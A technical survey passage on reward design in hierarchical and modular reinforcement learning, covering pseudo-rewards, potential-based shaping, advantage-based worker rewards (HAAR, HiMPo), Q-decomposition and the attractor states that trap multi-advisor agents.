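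A bad pseudo-reward can also make the loss arbitrarily large. Suppose the square just before the upper door has a hazard with a penalty of $L$, so that the robot should now leave by the lower door. If the designer has given the lower door a pseudo-reward of $-10L$, the robot still takes the upper door and incurs the penalty. If $L$ is a million, the robot loses about a million points and saves only a few moves. Exit does receive the environment's penalty in this example, but the pseudo-reward outweighs it.

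### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Designers can also add rewards during a task to guide learning, a practice called reward shaping. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell define the bonus for moving from state $s$ to $s'$ in terms of the potential $\Phi$ of each state:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The proof that such bonuses leave the best policy unchanged is short. Over a run through states $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$, the bonuses add the following amount to the return:

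$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big] + \gamma^2\big[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big] + \dots = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Each positive term cancels the negative term in the next bracket, which leaves only the potential of the starting state. The agent can't change where it started, so the bonus shifts the return of every policy by the same amount. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that this holds for each run, and therefore for bad policies as well as the best one.

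Potential-based shaping subtracts $\Phi(s)$ from the Q-value of every action in each state $s$, so advantages are unchanged. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that shaping preserves the full ordering of policies. Shaping therefore passes both the same-optimum and the same-direction tests for a single learner that also receives the task's reward.

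*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a loop can earn a bonus, although people sometimes explain the result by saying that it can't. Suppose every state has a potential of $-10$ and the discount factor is 0.9. Each step, including those around a loop, then earns a bonus of $0.9 \times (-10) + 10 = 1$. But in a task that never ends, every policy collects the same bonuses, with a discounted total of 10, so they give looping no advantage.

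Giving a bonus for progress without an equal penalty for retreat breaks the rule, which is why Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle program rode in circles. A 2016 lecture by Toryn Klassen on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* illustrates the problem with a few positions in a row. Each move gives a reward of $-1$, reaching the goal gives 100, and each move towards the goal gives a bonus of 3. Moving forward and then back therefore gives a total of $2 - 1 = 1$. Without discounting, the bicycle can repeat this until its total exceeds the reward for reaching the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 for each move away from the goal, the two moves give $2 - 4 = -2$, the same total as without the bonus and penalty.

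Lecture notes from Brown University (2024) describe the same fault in a football robot that receives a bonus for getting the ball. The robot can collect more reward by touching the ball repeatedly than by scoring. If the bonus came from a potential for having the ball, the robot would lose the bonus each time it lost the ball.

Potentials can also reward sub-goals. One of the experiments by Ng, Harada and Russell used a grid where the agent has to collect four flags in order and then reach the goal. They set the potential to

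$$\Phi(s) = -\frac{5 - n - 0.5}{5}\,t,$$

where $n$ is the number of sub-goals reached so far and $t$ is an estimate of the number of steps to the goal. If $t$ is 40, the potential rises from $-36$ to $-28$ when the agent picks up the first flag, so the flag earns 8 points. The agent can't earn those points again by revisiting the flag, because the state records that it already has it.

The ideal potential is the best achievable value of each state, since shaping then reduces the remaining values to zero and makes learning easy. The ideal pseudo-reward is also the value of the state where the sub-task ends, so the designer has to guess much the same quantity in both methods. A poor potential can slow learning but doesn't change the best policy, whereas a poor pseudo-reward can change which policy is best for the sub-task.

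Potentials therefore can't correct a bad choice of pseudo-rewards. If a run stops after $T$ steps, the bonuses add up to $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$, and the first term depends on where the agent stopped. To keep the guarantee, the designer has to set the potential of the final state to 0. In a sub-task, any other value would act as a pseudo-reward. Potentials can help Exit find the doors faster, but if they are 0 at both doors, Exit still learns to prefer the same door.

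*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reviews later attempts to loosen the rule. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) showed that the potential may also change over time. Potentials that depend on the action shift the Q-values of different actions by different amounts, so the learner has to undo the shift before it uses those values. Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015) proposed a way to convert any bonus into a potential of this kind, but Behboudian and colleagues (2022) showed that the conversion can change the best policy. Their own method shrinks the bonus to zero during training.

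### Arriving in the wrong state

A sub-task policy can always reach its target and still end in a state that makes the next sub-task harder. Jothimurugan, Bastani and Alur (2021), in *Abstract Value Iteration for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot that drives through a series of rooms but can't reverse. Its sub-goals are the doorways. If it arrives in a doorway facing right, it can easily continue to the next room on the right, but the same journey is much harder if it arrives facing left. Giving the same reward for any position in the doorway doesn't train the policy to arrive with one heading rather than the other.

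The two-door problem also arises within a single doorway, since end states with different true values receive the same pseudo-reward. Making each heading a separate sub-goal would not solve it, because the robot can face infinitely many directions.

Jothimurugan and colleagues derive two conditions for good sub-goal regions. The regions should be bottlenecks that the robot has to pass through anyway, and all the states within a region should be about equally good starting points for what follows. They measure the second condition with two gaps. For any option, $\varepsilon_T$ is the largest difference that the starting state within a region can make to the discounted probability of reaching another region, and $\varepsilon_R$ is the largest difference it can make to the reward on the way. With $m$ regions, planning cautiously over the regions loses at most

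$$\frac{(1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon_R + m\,\varepsilon_T}{(1-\gamma)\,(1-\gamma - m\,\varepsilon_T)}$$

compared with the best use of the same options.

The bound holds only if $m\,\varepsilon_T$ is smaller than $1-\gamma$. With ten regions and a discount factor of 0.99, $\varepsilon_T$ has to stay below 0.001. Few real doorways would be that uniform, so the theorem is more useful as a guide to choosing regions than as a guarantee.

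A second algorithm, designed for practical use, has no guarantee. It plans a route, measures how well each option works from the states in which the robot actually arrives, and plans again. It outperformed HIRO on a maze of rooms and on tasks with the simulated ant. A version that ignored the differences within regions did poorly.

Randomness inside a sub-task is another source of loss. Chua, Lei and Lee (2021), in *Provable Hierarchy-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, study environments made of clusters of states with a few exits, such as rooms with gates. The learner has a policy for reaching each exit and has to combine these policies to solve a new task. If every sub-task policy is perfect, the remaining loss per episode is, up to a constant factor, at most

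$$\big[\delta k + \beta(1+\delta)\sqrt{k}\,\big]\,W + \zeta H.$$

Here $k$ is the number of exits that the best policy normally uses, $W$ is an upper bound on the number of steps needed to cross a cluster, and $H$ is the length of the episode. For the time it takes to reach an exit, $\delta$ measures how far the best average exceeds the shortest possible time, and $\beta$ measures how much the time varies. The last term accounts for the small probability $\zeta$ that the best policy needs more than $k$ exits.

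If movement within the clusters is fully predictable, $\delta$ and $\beta$ are zero and only the last term remains. Otherwise, a policy for the whole task could change where the agent is heading after an unlucky slip, whereas a sub-task policy keeps it heading for the same exit.

### Finishing a sub-task that is no longer worth finishing

*On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Jing, 2026) separates two kinds of loss that come from committing to a sub-task until it ends. Execution loss occurs when the agent continues a sub-task after another has become more valuable. Policy loss occurs because the upper level learned to choose sub-tasks on the assumption that it would have to finish each one.

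Their grid example, with a cost of 1 per step, gives these returns:

| Upper-level policy trained to | Agent finishes each sub-task | Agent chooses again at every step |
|---|---|---|
| finish each sub-task | −12 | −11 |
| choose again at every step | −14 | −8 |

Commitment lowers the score by four points in total, from $-8$ to $-12$. Letting the agent reconsider, without any retraining, recovers one point, and retraining the upper level recovers the other three. Retraining alone can do harm, because a policy that relies on reconsidering scores $-14$, worse than the original, if the agent then has to finish everything it starts.

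Liu and Jing proved that reconsidering at every step can't lower the return of a two-level hierarchy if the upper level's policy is optimal for the way it was trained to act. For deeper hierarchies, the theorem also requires that any choice available to a lower sub-task be available to the one above it. Without this condition, reconsidering can reduce the return, because the lower sub-tasks may be maximising different rewards.

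The test environment was a grid of four connected rooms where random events push the agent off course. In a setting with eight options, the agent took 28.9 steps on average when it finished every option and 23.4 when it could reconsider its choice before an option ended. Training for that way of acting lowered the average to 16.8. Each change reduced the average in all twelve settings.

After training, the team also let hierarchical actor-critic choose a new sub-goal at every step. Its success rate rose from 49.1% to 72.1% on one task with the simulated ant, but by only two or three percentage points on three other tasks. On a simulated running robot, the gains were small compared with the variation between runs.

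Agents that reconsidered their choice of sub-task at every step from the start of training did worse, probably because committing to a sub-task helps the agent explore. Liu and Jing's one-stage method therefore has the agent finish its sub-tasks while it gathers experience, but trains the upper level as if it could choose a new sub-task at every step.

Dietterich credits Kaelbling (1993) with the idea of abandoning the hierarchy's commitments after training. He used it in MAXQ, where it requires the upper levels to learn values for every state, including those in the middle of a sub-task. With Liu and Jing's version, which uses options, the designer also doesn't have to guess about end states. When an option stops, its learning target includes the upper level's current estimate of the value of the state where it stopped. In the two-room example, the estimates for the doors would approach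 $-2$ and $-6$ as the upper level learned.

### Writing the rewards from a person's instructions

Potential-based shaping doesn't help when a person wants to change which policy is optimal. For example, someone who asks a kitchen robot to chop the tomatoes before the onions wants a different policy from the one that maximises the task's reward. In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, Qian, Seo and colleagues have a language model write extra rewards for such requests, with a separate function for each level. The lower level's function can depend on the current sub-task, and the upper level's can also depend on the previous one, so it can reward a particular order.

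For each level, GPT-4o writes eight candidate reward functions as code. The system trains lower-level policies on the usual reward for completing sub-tasks plus the new reward, and discards policies that no longer complete their sub-tasks reliably. It then trains upper-level policies in the same way and keeps only the combinations that still earn enough of the task's own reward.

The team compared this with having a language model write a single reward function, based on the state and the basic action, for both levels to use. In a rescue game, the instructions were to deliver all the supplies of one type before starting on another and to avoid danger zones while carrying them. In a simulated household, the agent had to alternate between apples and eggs and keep away from a stool when fetching or delivering an egg. The third task was to make a salad, with a preferred order for chopping the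 ingredients.

Among reward functions that still let the agent complete the task, separate rewards led to full compliance with the instructions more often than a single reward did. The shares were 69% versus 12.5% in the rescue game, 62.5% versus 0% in the household, and 93% versus 10% in the kitchen.

The single reward failed in the first two settings largely because the state did not record what the agent had delivered last. The language model's code often used a nonexistent variable for this, which made the code invalid, or tried to infer the last delivery from the agent's position. Qian and colleagues prove that separate rewards can express instructions that a single one can't, but the proof depends on the state lacking this information. A designer who added the last delivery to the state could write the same rule as a single reward. The kitchen result is stronger evidence for separate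 rewards, because a single reward could have expressed the chopping order there. Only one candidate got it right, because the code had to work out from coordinates which vegetable the agent was chopping.

Thirty people also watched videos of the agents in the rescue game and the kitchen and rated from 1 to 5 how well the agents followed the instructions. For the chopping order, agents with separate rewards scored 4.47 and those with a single reward scored 1.70. For delivering one type of supply at a time, the scores were 4.76 and 2.42. Both kinds of agents received similar ratings for avoiding danger zones, as one would expect, since the state does show whether the agent is carrying something.

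The extra rewards have no guarantee like the one for potentials. The system protects performance on the task only by discarding policies that fall below a threshold, so it can still accept a reward function that makes the agent somewhat worse at the task.

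## Paying lower levels the upper level's advantage

The best pseudo-reward for a sub-task is the true value of the state where it ends, but the designer usually has to guess that value. A manager trained on the task's reward already estimates it. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Advantage-Based Auxiliary Rewards*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2019) used the manager's estimates to reward the worker. Their method, HAAR, needs neither hand-written pseudo-rewards nor a measure of distance to a sub-goal.

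### Splitting the advantage over a skill's steps

In HAAR, the manager picks one of several skills and the worker runs it for $k$ steps. The manager's reward, $r^h$, is the total task reward from those steps. HAAR compares the outcome with what the manager's value function $V_h$ predicted and gives the worker an equal share of the difference at every step:

$$r^l = \frac{A_h}{k} = \frac{r^h + \gamma_h V_h(s') - V_h(s)}{k}$$

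Here $s$ and $s'$ are the states in which the skill started and stopped, and $\gamma_h$ is the manager's discount factor, which applies once per skill. Suppose a skill runs for five steps and collects a reward of 2, while the value of the state falls from 10 to 9.5. Without discounting, the advantage is $2 + 9.5 - 10 = 1.5$, so the worker receives 0.3 at each step. If the value had fallen to 7, the worker would have received $-0.2$ at each step despite collecting the same reward.

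Rewarding the worker with the upper level's advantage solves Dietterich's two-door problem. Suppose the robot habitually leaves by the lower door, so its starting square has a value of $-8$. The upper door has a value of $-2$ and the lower door $-6$. The worker receives a total of $-4 - 2 + 8 = 2$ for leaving by the upper door and $-2 - 6 + 8 = 0$ for leaving by the lower one. It therefore learns to use the upper door without anyone setting a pseudo-reward for either.

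HAAR rewards the worker with the manager's advantage, whether or not the worker follows the manager's order. In the delivery robot example, parcels arrive 10% of the time by the lift and 40% of the time by the stairs. If the robot is equally likely to end up at either, its value before setting off is 0.25. Reaching the lift then has an advantage of $-0.15$ and reaching the stairs one of $+0.15$, whichever the manager ordered. The worker therefore learns to favour the stairs even when the order is "lift". This raises the shared objective, whereas training the worker to obey would have lowered it, but the order no longer determines where the robot goes. If every skill converges on the same behaviour, the manager's choice between skills has no effect.

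Li and colleagues guard against this by letting the worker observe only the state of the robot's joints. The worker can learn to walk and turn better, but it can't take over the choice of route because it can't observe the walls or the goal.

### Why raising the worker's reward raises the joint return

The proof compares the return before and after the worker changes its policy while the manager keeps its own. Call these returns $J$ and $J'$. Number the skills in a run 0, 1, 2 and so on, and let $A_j$ be the advantage of skill $j$, measured with the value function of the old policies. Along a run under the new policy, the discounted advantages add up to

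$$\sum_j \gamma_h^{\,j} A_j = \sum_j \gamma_h^{\,j}\big[r_j + \gamma_h V_h(s_{j+1}) - V_h(s_j)\big] = \sum_j \gamma_h^{\,j} r_j - V_h(s_0).$$

This reward has the same form as potential-based shaping, and here too every value except the first cancels. On average, the rewards on the right add up to $J'$, and the value of the starting state is $J$. The expected sum of advantages is therefore $J' - J$, the amount by which the new policy improves on the old one.

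The worker doesn't maximise quite that sum. It receives $A_j/k$ at each of $k$ steps and discounts each step by its own factor, $\gamma_l$, so its return is

$$\sum_j \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \gamma_l^{\,jk+i}\,\frac{A_j}{k} = \frac{1-\gamma_l^{\,k}}{k(1-\gamma_l)} \sum_j \gamma_l^{\,jk} A_j.$$

The fraction in front is a positive constant, and the sum after it differs from the earlier one only in having $\gamma_l^{\,k}$ in place of $\gamma_h$. If $\gamma_l^{\,k}$ and $\gamma_h$ are close, the worker's expected return is roughly a positive constant times $J' - J$, and a change that raises one raises the other. The manager receives the task's reward, so with the worker fixed, its return is the joint return.

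Li and colleagues state four conditions: one level stays fixed while the other learns, both discount factors are close to 1, $k$ is not very large, and each level's update improves that level's own return. In practice, they dropped the first condition and updated both levels from the same batch of experience. This was about twice as fast as alternating updates and reached the same success rate in the ant maze.

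Their settings also fit the condition on $k$ poorly when skills are long. Both discount factors were 0.99, so the manager weights the next skill's advantage at 99%, while the worker weights it at $0.99^k$, which is 90% for ten-step skills, 37% for 100-step skills, and under 1% for the 500-step skills in one of the tasks. Setting $\gamma_l$ to the $k$-th root of $\gamma_h$ would remove the mismatch and make the second half of the proof exact.

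Where the conditions hold, HAAR passes the same-direction test, and the worker's best policy for its own reward is also its best policy for the task, given what the manager does. The two levels can still settle on a pair of policies that neither can improve alone, like the two robots at the worse door.

### Mazes without coordinates

Li and colleagues tested HAAR on three simulated tasks. In two of them, an ant and a swimming robot each had to reach a goal in a C-shaped maze. In the third, the ant had to gather food while avoiding bombs. Reaching the goal of a maze earned 1,000 points, and the ant lost 10 points if it fell over. The manager detected walls and objects with a range sensor, and neither level had access to the robot's coordinates.

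The main comparison was with SNN4HRL, an earlier method that trains skills in advance and then freezes them. Both methods started from the same six skills. HAAR learned faster and got better final results on all three tasks, and in the swimmer's maze it succeeded almost every time after fewer than 200 rounds of training. Freezing the skills hurt the ant more than the swimmer, because the ant can trip. TRPO, a standard method without a hierarchy, almost never reached the goal in either maze. In the gathering task, it learned to stand still to avoid falling.

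These results show that adapting skills to a task is better than freezing them. SNN4HRL doesn't train its skills on the task, so comparing against it doesn't test whether the manager's advantage is a better reward than the task's own.

HIRO and hierarchical actor-critic did no better than TRPO in the ant's maze, even when the goal was directly in front of the robot, and Li and colleagues left them out of their graphs. Both methods have to measure how close the robot is to a sub-goal, which is hard without coordinates. HIRO had solved an ant maze when it had coordinates. The comparison is therefore evidence that HAAR works with a wider range of sensors, but not that rewarding obedience to sub-goals is worse where distances are easy to measure.

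HAAR started with long skills, which carry the robot further while it explores, and gradually shortened them to allow finer control. In the ant's maze, the skill length $k$ fell from 100 to 10, which sped up learning but made no notable difference to the final result. The trained policies also gave the ant a head start in a mirrored maze and a spiral one.

### Equal shares and the step that mattered

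HAAR gives every step of a skill the same reward. If four of the five steps in the first example were useful and one was a mistake, all five would still receive 0.3, and the worker would need many runs to learn which one to change.

*HAVEN* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2021) applied the scheme to teams in the video game StarCraft II and in simulated football. It dealt with this problem by adding the task's own reward at each step to the worker's share of the advantage. The proof still works because the extra reward pushes the worker in the same direction. On one StarCraft map, workers that received only the advantage did far worse than those that received both rewards. On another map, workers that received only the task's reward did poorly. Results also tended to get worse as $k$ grew, as one would expect from both the proof's condition and the blurring of credit.

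The same question has come up in training language models, where the upper-level decision is a whole message and the lower-level decisions are its tokens, the word-sized pieces the model writes. In *ArCHer* (2024), the lower level receives the upper level's Q-value for the finished message as a single reward at the end. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead gives every token the advantage of its whole message, then adds the token's own estimated advantage within the message minus the average of those estimates across the message. If a message has an advantage of 1.5 and its three tokens have local estimates of 0, 0.3 and 0.6, the tokens receive 1.2, 1.5 and 1.8, which still average 1.5.

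On a benchmark of difficult search questions, a small model trained with equal shares answered 41.8% correctly, and the correction raised this to 48.1%. Doubling the correction's strength lost about half the gain. PPO, a standard method that estimates an advantage for each token, reached 40.9%. Ren and colleagues trained each version only once, and the equal-shares version also differs from PPO in how it updates the policy, so its 0.9-point lead is weak evidence for equal shares. The gain from the correction is much larger and also appeared on two other search benchmarks. Ren and colleagues use the advantage directly to weight each update, whereas HAAR treats it as a reward that the worker accumulates, but equal shares lose the same information in both methods.

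### Three levels and many agents

Marzi and colleagues' method, HiMPo, extends the scheme to three levels and many agents. The manager sends each sub-manager a goal that lasts $K\alpha$ steps. During that time, the sub-manager sends each of its workers $K$ goals in turn, each lasting $\alpha$ steps. Each worker is one agent acting in the environment. The goals are vectors whose meaning the system learns.

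Let $\bar r^{\,w}_t$ be the reward that the environment gives worker $w$ at step $t$, and let $C_s$ be the group of workers under sub-manager $s$. The manager's reward for a goal is the average amount that the workers in the group collect while the goal lasts:

$$r^{m\to s}_t = \operatorname*{mean}_{w \in C_s} \sum_{i=0}^{K\alpha-1} \bar r^{\,w}_{t+i}$$

The sub-manager's reward for a goal is a share of the manager's advantage plus whatever the worker with that goal collects:

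$$r^{s\to w}_t = \frac{A^{m\to s}_t}{K} + \sum_{i=0}^{\alpha-1} \bar r^{\,w}_{t+i}$$

The worker receives only a share of the sub-manager's advantage:

$$r^{w}_t = \frac{A^{s\to w}_t}{\alpha}$$

Suppose $K$ is 2, $\alpha$ is 5 and the manager's goal has an advantage of 3. In the first five steps, one worker collects a reward of 4 and another collects nothing. The sub-manager receives $3/2 + 4 = 5.5$ for the first worker's goal and $3/2 = 1.5$ for the second's. If the first worker's goal has an advantage of 2, that worker receives $2/5 = 0.4$ at each step.

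The example also shows why sub-managers need the added local term. The manager's advantage is a single number for the whole group over all ten steps. Without the local term, the sub-manager would receive 1.5 for every goal it sent during those steps, regardless of which worker received the goal or what the result was. Workers don't need such a term because the sub-manager's advantage already differs between workers.

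Marzi and colleagues prove for each level that the policy that maximises the level's own return also maximises the return the agent collects from the environment. For the manager, this follows almost directly from its reward. For the other two levels, the proofs repeat HAAR's argument, and the local term adds the task's return to a positive multiple of the advantages.

The theorems keep HAAR's main assumptions that the other levels stay fixed, the discount factors are close to 1, and $K$ and $\alpha$ are not too large. They also assume that all agents have the same kinds of observations, the same actions and the same reward function, and therefore the same expected return. Without this, a manager could raise its group's average while making one agent worse off. The proofs also assume that each agent stays in its first sub-manager's group for the whole run, although agents change groups as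 they move in one of the experiments.

### What workers do when they also receive the task's reward

Marzi and colleagues varied the rewards on two tasks. In the foraging task, ten agents search a grid for food. An agent earns an immediate reward for eating an item but nothing for delivering it to a landmark, although the delivery prolongs the episode, giving all the agents more time to eat. Episodes are initially limited to 100 steps and can be extended to at most 500. The harder versions have larger grids and sparser food. This task uses only two levels, with one manager directly above all the workers.

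In the sampling task, robots explore an area and earn a reward for each new cell they visit, with higher rewards in some places. This task uses all three levels, with one sub-manager for each quarter of the area. The scores are average returns with standard deviations, over eight runs for foraging and six for sampling.

| Rewards | Foraging, easy | Foraging, medium | Foraging, hard | Sampling, 3 robots | Sampling, 5 robots | Sampling, 7 robots |
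|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiMPo | 1467 ± 183 | 1221 ± 138 | 1168 ± 155 | 66 ± 4 | 102 ± 9 | 121 ± 16 |
| Workers also receive the task's reward | 1682 ± 290 | 768 ± 435 | 381 ± 12 | 68 ± 4 | 91 ± 9 | 117 ± 12 |
| Workers receive only the task's reward | 565 ± 217 | 446 ± 9 | 375 ± 14 | 73 ± 4 | 103 ± 7 | 117 ± 14 |
| Sub-managers have no local term | – | – | – | 33 ± 6 | 52 ± 4 | 67 ± 7 |

On the hard foraging task, HiMPo scored about three times as high as either version in which workers received the task's reward. On the easy task, giving workers both rewards produced the highest average, although the two spreads overlap. The version with both rewards had a very large spread on the medium task, which suggests that some runs learned to deliver food and others didn't.

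The theorems can't explain these gaps. A worker that receives the task's reward already has the right objective, and adding this reward to the advantage shouldn't change which policy is best, since the sub-manager's own reward is a sum of the same kind. More likely, the workers settled on eating before they learned what a delivery was worth. Eating brings reward immediately, while a delivery takes a long series of actions and brings reward only through later meals. A learner will therefore favor delivery only if its value function already reflects the extra time. The manager's advantage includes that value, but adding the immediate reward for eating can outweigh it.

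On the sampling task, the immediate reward is a good guide to what the robots should do. The first three versions scored similarly, with overlapping spreads for every team size. Removing the local term roughly halved the score for every team size, as one would expect if sub-managers could no longer tell their goals apart.

Xu and colleagues found the seemingly opposite result, that workers did far worse without the task's reward. However, their workers shared one reward and one advantage across the whole team, while each worker in HiMPo's foraging task has its own advantage. The immediate reward probably also matters more in a battle, where useful actions bring rewards quickly, than in a task where it leads agents to eat food they should deliver.

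When Marzi and colleagues tested HiMPo on StarCraft battles where all agents receive the same reward, two standard methods without a hierarchy did better. With a shared reward, the manager has to infer what each worker contributed.

How the robots were grouped also mattered. On the sampling task with seven robots, the score was 121 when the groups followed the robots' positions, 96 with no sub-managers, and 82 when robots kept their first sub-manager for the whole episode. Adding sub-managers as a third level therefore helped only when the groups changed as the robots moved. In the foraging task, the manager's goals normally lasted five steps. Shorter goals helped on the easier versions but could hurt performance on the hard one, where finding and delivering food takes longer.

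### When the manager's values are wrong

The proofs use the manager's true values, but a real manager has only estimates. Suppose that in the first example, the manager's estimate for the state where the skill ends is 12.5 instead of the true 9.5. The advantage rises from 1.5 to 4.5, and the worker receives 0.9 at each step instead of 0.3. The next skill starts from the same state, so the same error lowers its advantage by 3. Without discounting, the error cancels over the whole run, as long as the estimates stay fixed and the program gives the final state a value of zero.

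With HAAR's discount factors, the cancellation is incomplete because the worker discounts the later correction more heavily than the manager does. About 9% of the error remains for skills of ten steps, 62% for skills of 100 steps and 98% for skills of 500. The worker can then increase its reward by steering towards states that the manager overrates, even when this doesn't improve the shared objective. Even an error that cancels fully slows learning, because it gives too much credit to one skill and too little to the next.

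Estimates are worst at the start of training, when the manager has rarely or never reached the goal. Li and colleagues pretrain the skills partly for this reason, since a robot that can already walk sooner finds rewards the manager can learn from. HAAR still beat SNN4HRL in the ant's maze when both started from random skills, but HAAR did better with trained ones.

Xu and colleagues tested the effect of poor estimates directly by training the manager's value function with a simpler rule that relies on the behaviour of older policies, and performance fell. They also tried replacing the separate value function with the best Q-value, which they subtracted from the Q-value of the chosen action. This didn't work well, possibly because the Q-values of actions other than the best were inaccurate.

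In *HiPER*, a method for language-model agents, an upper level picks sub-goals, and the lower level's last step under each sub-goal is credited with the upper level's estimate of what follows. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) show that errors in both levels' value functions bias the learning signal, and that the bias disappears if the values are exact and the method uses full returns. The upper level's estimates don't have to be accurate everywhere, though. Ren and colleagues show that the error in a message's advantage depends only on the estimates at the points between messages, because the estimates inside a message cancel.

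Even poor estimates can be better than none. In HiMPo's sampling task, a robot that crosses into another quarter gets a new sub-manager, so its reward may draw on the estimates of several sub-managers in turn. Marzi and colleagues found that rewards worked best when they used these estimates only for the first part of a run. Using them for longer, or not at all, gave worse results.

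## Splitting the objective among sub-agents and adding up their values

Many tasks involve several concerns that matter at every step. A delivery robot, for example, has to arrive on time while avoiding bumping into people. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars (2003) gave each concern its own sub-agent and let all the sub-agents influence every action, with no manager setting sub-goals.

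The method needs a shared reward that is a sum of known terms, $r = r_1 + \dots + r_n$. (If a team receives only the total, the system also has to learn how to split it.) Each sub-agent learns Q-values for its own term and passes them to an arbitrator, which takes the action with the largest total:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_{j} Q_j(s,a)$$

Suppose the delivery robot can take a left, middle or right corridor. The punctuality sub-agent values them at 10, 8 and 0, and the safety sub-agent at 0, 7 and 9. The totals are 10, 15 and 9, so the arbitrator picks the middle corridor, which neither sub-agent ranks first. If each sub-agent only recommended its favourite, the arbitrator would have to choose between left and right. Some designs still use recommendations. In *Modular Reinforcement Learning For Cooperative Swarms* (2026), each robot has one learner per spatial feature, and a fixed procedure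 called the council combines their advice.

Splitting the reward can also make each learning problem much smaller. *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) gives the example of a bunny that looks for food and avoids a wolf on a five-by-five grid. A single learner has to track three positions, which gives 15,625 states. A food sub-agent and a wolf sub-agent would each track only two positions, which gives 625 states each.

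### When the total is correct

For any fixed policy $\pi$, the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so the sub-agents' Q-values add up exactly to the Q-value for the whole task:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_j Q_j^\pi(s,a)$$

This holds only if every sub-agent evaluates the same policy, with the same discount factor. Whether they do depends on the learning rule. After each step, a learner moves its old estimate towards a target made of the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of what comes next. Two standard rules differ in the second part:

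- Sarsa uses the action that the agent actually takes next, so the target is $r_j + \gamma Q_j(s',a')$.
- Q-learning uses the learner's own best next action, so the target is $r_j + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_j(s',a')$.

Q-learning and Sarsa both work for a single learner that chooses every action. A sub-agent doesn't have that control, because the arbitrator may choose an action that the sub-agent ranks low. Russell and Zimdars showed that sub-agents using Sarsa lead to a policy that is best for the whole task, while sub-agents using Q-learning don't.

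Q-learning fails here because a sum of maxima is at least as large as the maximum of the sum:

$$\sum_j \max_a Q_j(s,a) \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_j Q_j(s,a)$$

At the junction with three corridors, sub-agents that use Q-learning value arriving at $10 + 9 = 19$ in total (the left side), although the best corridor is worth only 15 (the right side). The error is largest where the sub-agents disagree most, so it draws the agent towards places where it can't satisfy all of them.

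Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, give a short proof that the right choice of next action removes the error. Let $\bar a$ be the arbitrator's best action in the next state, and let every sub-agent make the update

$$Q_j(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_j(s,a) + \alpha\big[r_j + \gamma Q_j(s',\bar a)\big],$$

where $\alpha$ is the size of the learning step. Adding up these updates gives the same formula with the total reward and the total Q-value in place of the separate ones. Since $\bar a$ maximises the total, this is ordinary Q-learning on the whole task. The proof assumes that every sub-agent observes the full state, which gives up the savings of the bunny example.

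In this version, each sub-agent only predicts how much of its own reward the common policy will collect, and the arbitrator chooses all the actions. This secures agreement without any sub-agent trying to maximise its own reward, whereas another approach is to choose a worker's reward carefully and let the worker maximise it.

### Waiting for ever between two goals

Laroche and colleagues show how badly an agent can behave when each sub-agent plans as if it will control the agent from the next step on. An agent stands between two goals, each worth 1, and has one sub-agent for each goal. It can wait, or it can reach either goal in one move and end the episode. The discount factor is 0.9.

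Moving to a goal scores 1, since one sub-agent gets its reward and the other gets nothing. Waiting scores $0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8$, because each sub-agent computes its value as if the agent will go to that sub-agent's goal on the next step. The arbitrator therefore waits. Nothing has changed on the next step, so it waits again, and the agent never receives a reward. The correct value of waiting for one step is 0.9, since the agent can reach only one of the goals.

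With goals worth $r_1$ and $r_2$, the agent waits for ever whenever

$$\gamma(r_1 + r_2) > \max(r_1, r_2).$$

Laroche and colleagues compare the waiting agent to Buridan's ass, the donkey in a paradox that is equally hungry and thirsty and dies because it can't choose between food and water. The agent can still wait when the goals are unequal. If they are worth 1 and 3, for example, waiting scores 3.6 and the better goal scores 3, so the agent waits. Adding some randomness to its choices doesn't fix the problem.

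They call such a state an attractor. With the sub-agents' rewards equally weighted, the general condition is

$$\max_a \sum_j Q_j(s,a) \;\le\; \gamma \sum_j \max_a Q_j(s,a).$$

The left side is the highest total value of any action, and the right side is the value the sub-agents would assign to spending an extra step in the same state. The agent would stay in such a state if it had an action for doing so.

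Navigation tasks produce attractors easily. In one of their examples, the agent stands next to a wall with three fruits around it, each two moves away in a different direction. A step towards one fruit takes the agent further from the other two, so the values for that step add up to $\gamma + 2\gamma^3$. Bumping into the wall leaves the agent in place, for a total of $3\gamma^2$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the totals are 2.36 and 2.43, so the agent bumps into the wall indefinitely. The same happens for any discount factor between 0.5 and 1.

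An agent can also get stuck moving between states. Laroche and colleagues place an agent in a two-by-two square with eight fruits around the outside. At a discount factor of 0.9, eating an adjacent fruit scores 6.21, while moving to another cell of the square scores 6.50. The new cell mirrors the old one, so the agent faces the same choice again and keeps moving without eating any fruit.

They prove that attractors can't arise under either of two conditions. One is that no sub-agent assigns any action a lower value than losing a turn. A scheduling system might meet this condition if each sub-agent is responsible for the progress of one job and no action sets a job back. Navigation doesn't meet it, because a step towards one place is usually a step away from another.

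The other condition covers tasks where the agent can undo any move and no reward is negative. If the agent has $|A|$ actions, there are no attractors as long as

$$\gamma \le \frac{1}{|A| - 1}.$$

With four directions of movement, the discount factor can be at most one third. Laroche and colleagues relax this to one half in practice, because an agent can get stuck only if some action keeps it among attractors. Even at one half, a reward ten steps away is worth less than a thousandth of an immediate one. Both limits ensure that the agent keeps making progress, but not that its policy is the best one.

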